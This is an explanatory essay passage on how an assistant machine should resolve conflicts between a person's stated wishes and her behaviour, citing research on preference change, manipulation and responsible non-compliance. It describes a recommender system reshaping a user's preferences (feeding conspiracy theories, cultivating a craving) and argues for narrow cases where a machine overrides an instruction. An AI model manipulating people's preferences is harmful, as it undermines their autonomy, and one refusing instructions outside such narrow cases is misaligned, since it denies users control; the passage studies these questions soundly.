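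The scores alone can't show whether an influence is bad. Suppose Bob's system gives him piano lessons, which he dislikes at first and later loves. The scores could be the same as with the conspiracy theories, but most people would judge the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which version of a person to serve, and find that each one either permits objectionable influence or is so cautious that the system can hardly do anything.

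Their most cautious proposal allows a course of action only if every version of the person that could come about considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails this test because the original Bob objects. The piano lessons would fail too. The test is too strict for a teacher or therapist, whose work is to change people, but it seems reasonable for a machine that nobody has asked to change anything.

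Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish changes like these from learning. If Pam tries oolong and finds that she likes it, she is better informed, and a machine can reasonably aim at what she would want with more information. If months of free coffee have given her a craving, her new preference is no better informed than her old one. They suggest that in such cases a machine should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of trying to maximise any one version of her preferences. A good human assistant wouldn't cultivate a habit in his employer to make her easier to please.

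To find out whether it produced the desire itself, a machine needs evidence that it couldn't have influenced. Armstrong suggests using the person's behaviour over a past period, such as the last year. For Pam, the machine could look at what she drank before it arrived, or let her pour her own drink on some mornings. A craving would last through a few such mornings, so her older choices are the better guide.

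### What to do about a conflict

When Pam says she wants one drink but her actions suggest another, the machine should first look for the cause, because the right response depends on it.

| Possible cause | How to check | What to do if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| She is wrong about a fact | Tell her the fact and see whether her request changes | Follow the request she makes once she knows |
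| The other option was missing or she overlooked it | Look at what was on offer each time | Ignore the choices she made without it |
| Habit | Put both options in front of her when she isn't in a hurry | Follow her word |
| Temptation | Ask what she would choose for next week | Apply any rule she has set for herself, and otherwise follow her word |
| Politeness or tactics | Ask in private, when nothing else depends on her answer | Give more weight to what she does |
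| She hasn't decided | Ask whether she would like more time | Show her the options and wait |
| The machine's own influence | Compare her choices from before it began to help | Stop pushing, and collect new evidence |
| A gap in the machine's model | See whether any reward function it considers explains her request | Obey, and ask what it has missed |

If the cause still isn't clear, the machine should ask Pam about one particular choice, naming both options without suggesting an answer. "Tea or coffee this morning?" is better than "Coffee, as usual?" or "Why do you keep drinking coffee?" The machine can then mention what it has noticed and ask what she would like it to do: "You've had coffee three times this week. Shall I bring tea anyway?" Pam can answer that even if she doesn't know why she keeps pouring coffee.

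A person's answer should normally decide what the machine does if the choice is hers and she knows the relevant facts, even if the machine's model still predicts that she is probably wrong. The machine's confidence may come from a gap in that model, and she has a claim to decide that doesn't depend on her being right. If a mistake would be expensive or impossible to undo, as with a non-refundable flight, the machine can tell her about the risk and ask her to confirm. It shouldn't keep asking until she gives the answer it predicted.

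There are a few exceptions to following the person's word. A toddler doesn't have the authority to direct a car. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" at a green light while a driver is running the red. The robot should stay put, because she wants to cross safely and doesn't know about the car. There is no time to ask her, but the robot can explain as soon as the car has passed. She also doesn't have the authority to give an order that would endanger other people.

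A machine that refuses an instruction should say so openly and offer another way to achieve what the person wanted. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports a study in which people rated a robot's possible replies to a supervisor who told it to carry an overloaded crate. In one reply, the robot says it can't lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly to move it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* adds that the user needs a way to override the machine's objection, which seems right when only the user is at risk.

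None of these exceptions applies to Pam's drink, so the machine should bring her tea. If she lets it go cold three mornings in a row, the machine has a good reason to ask again.
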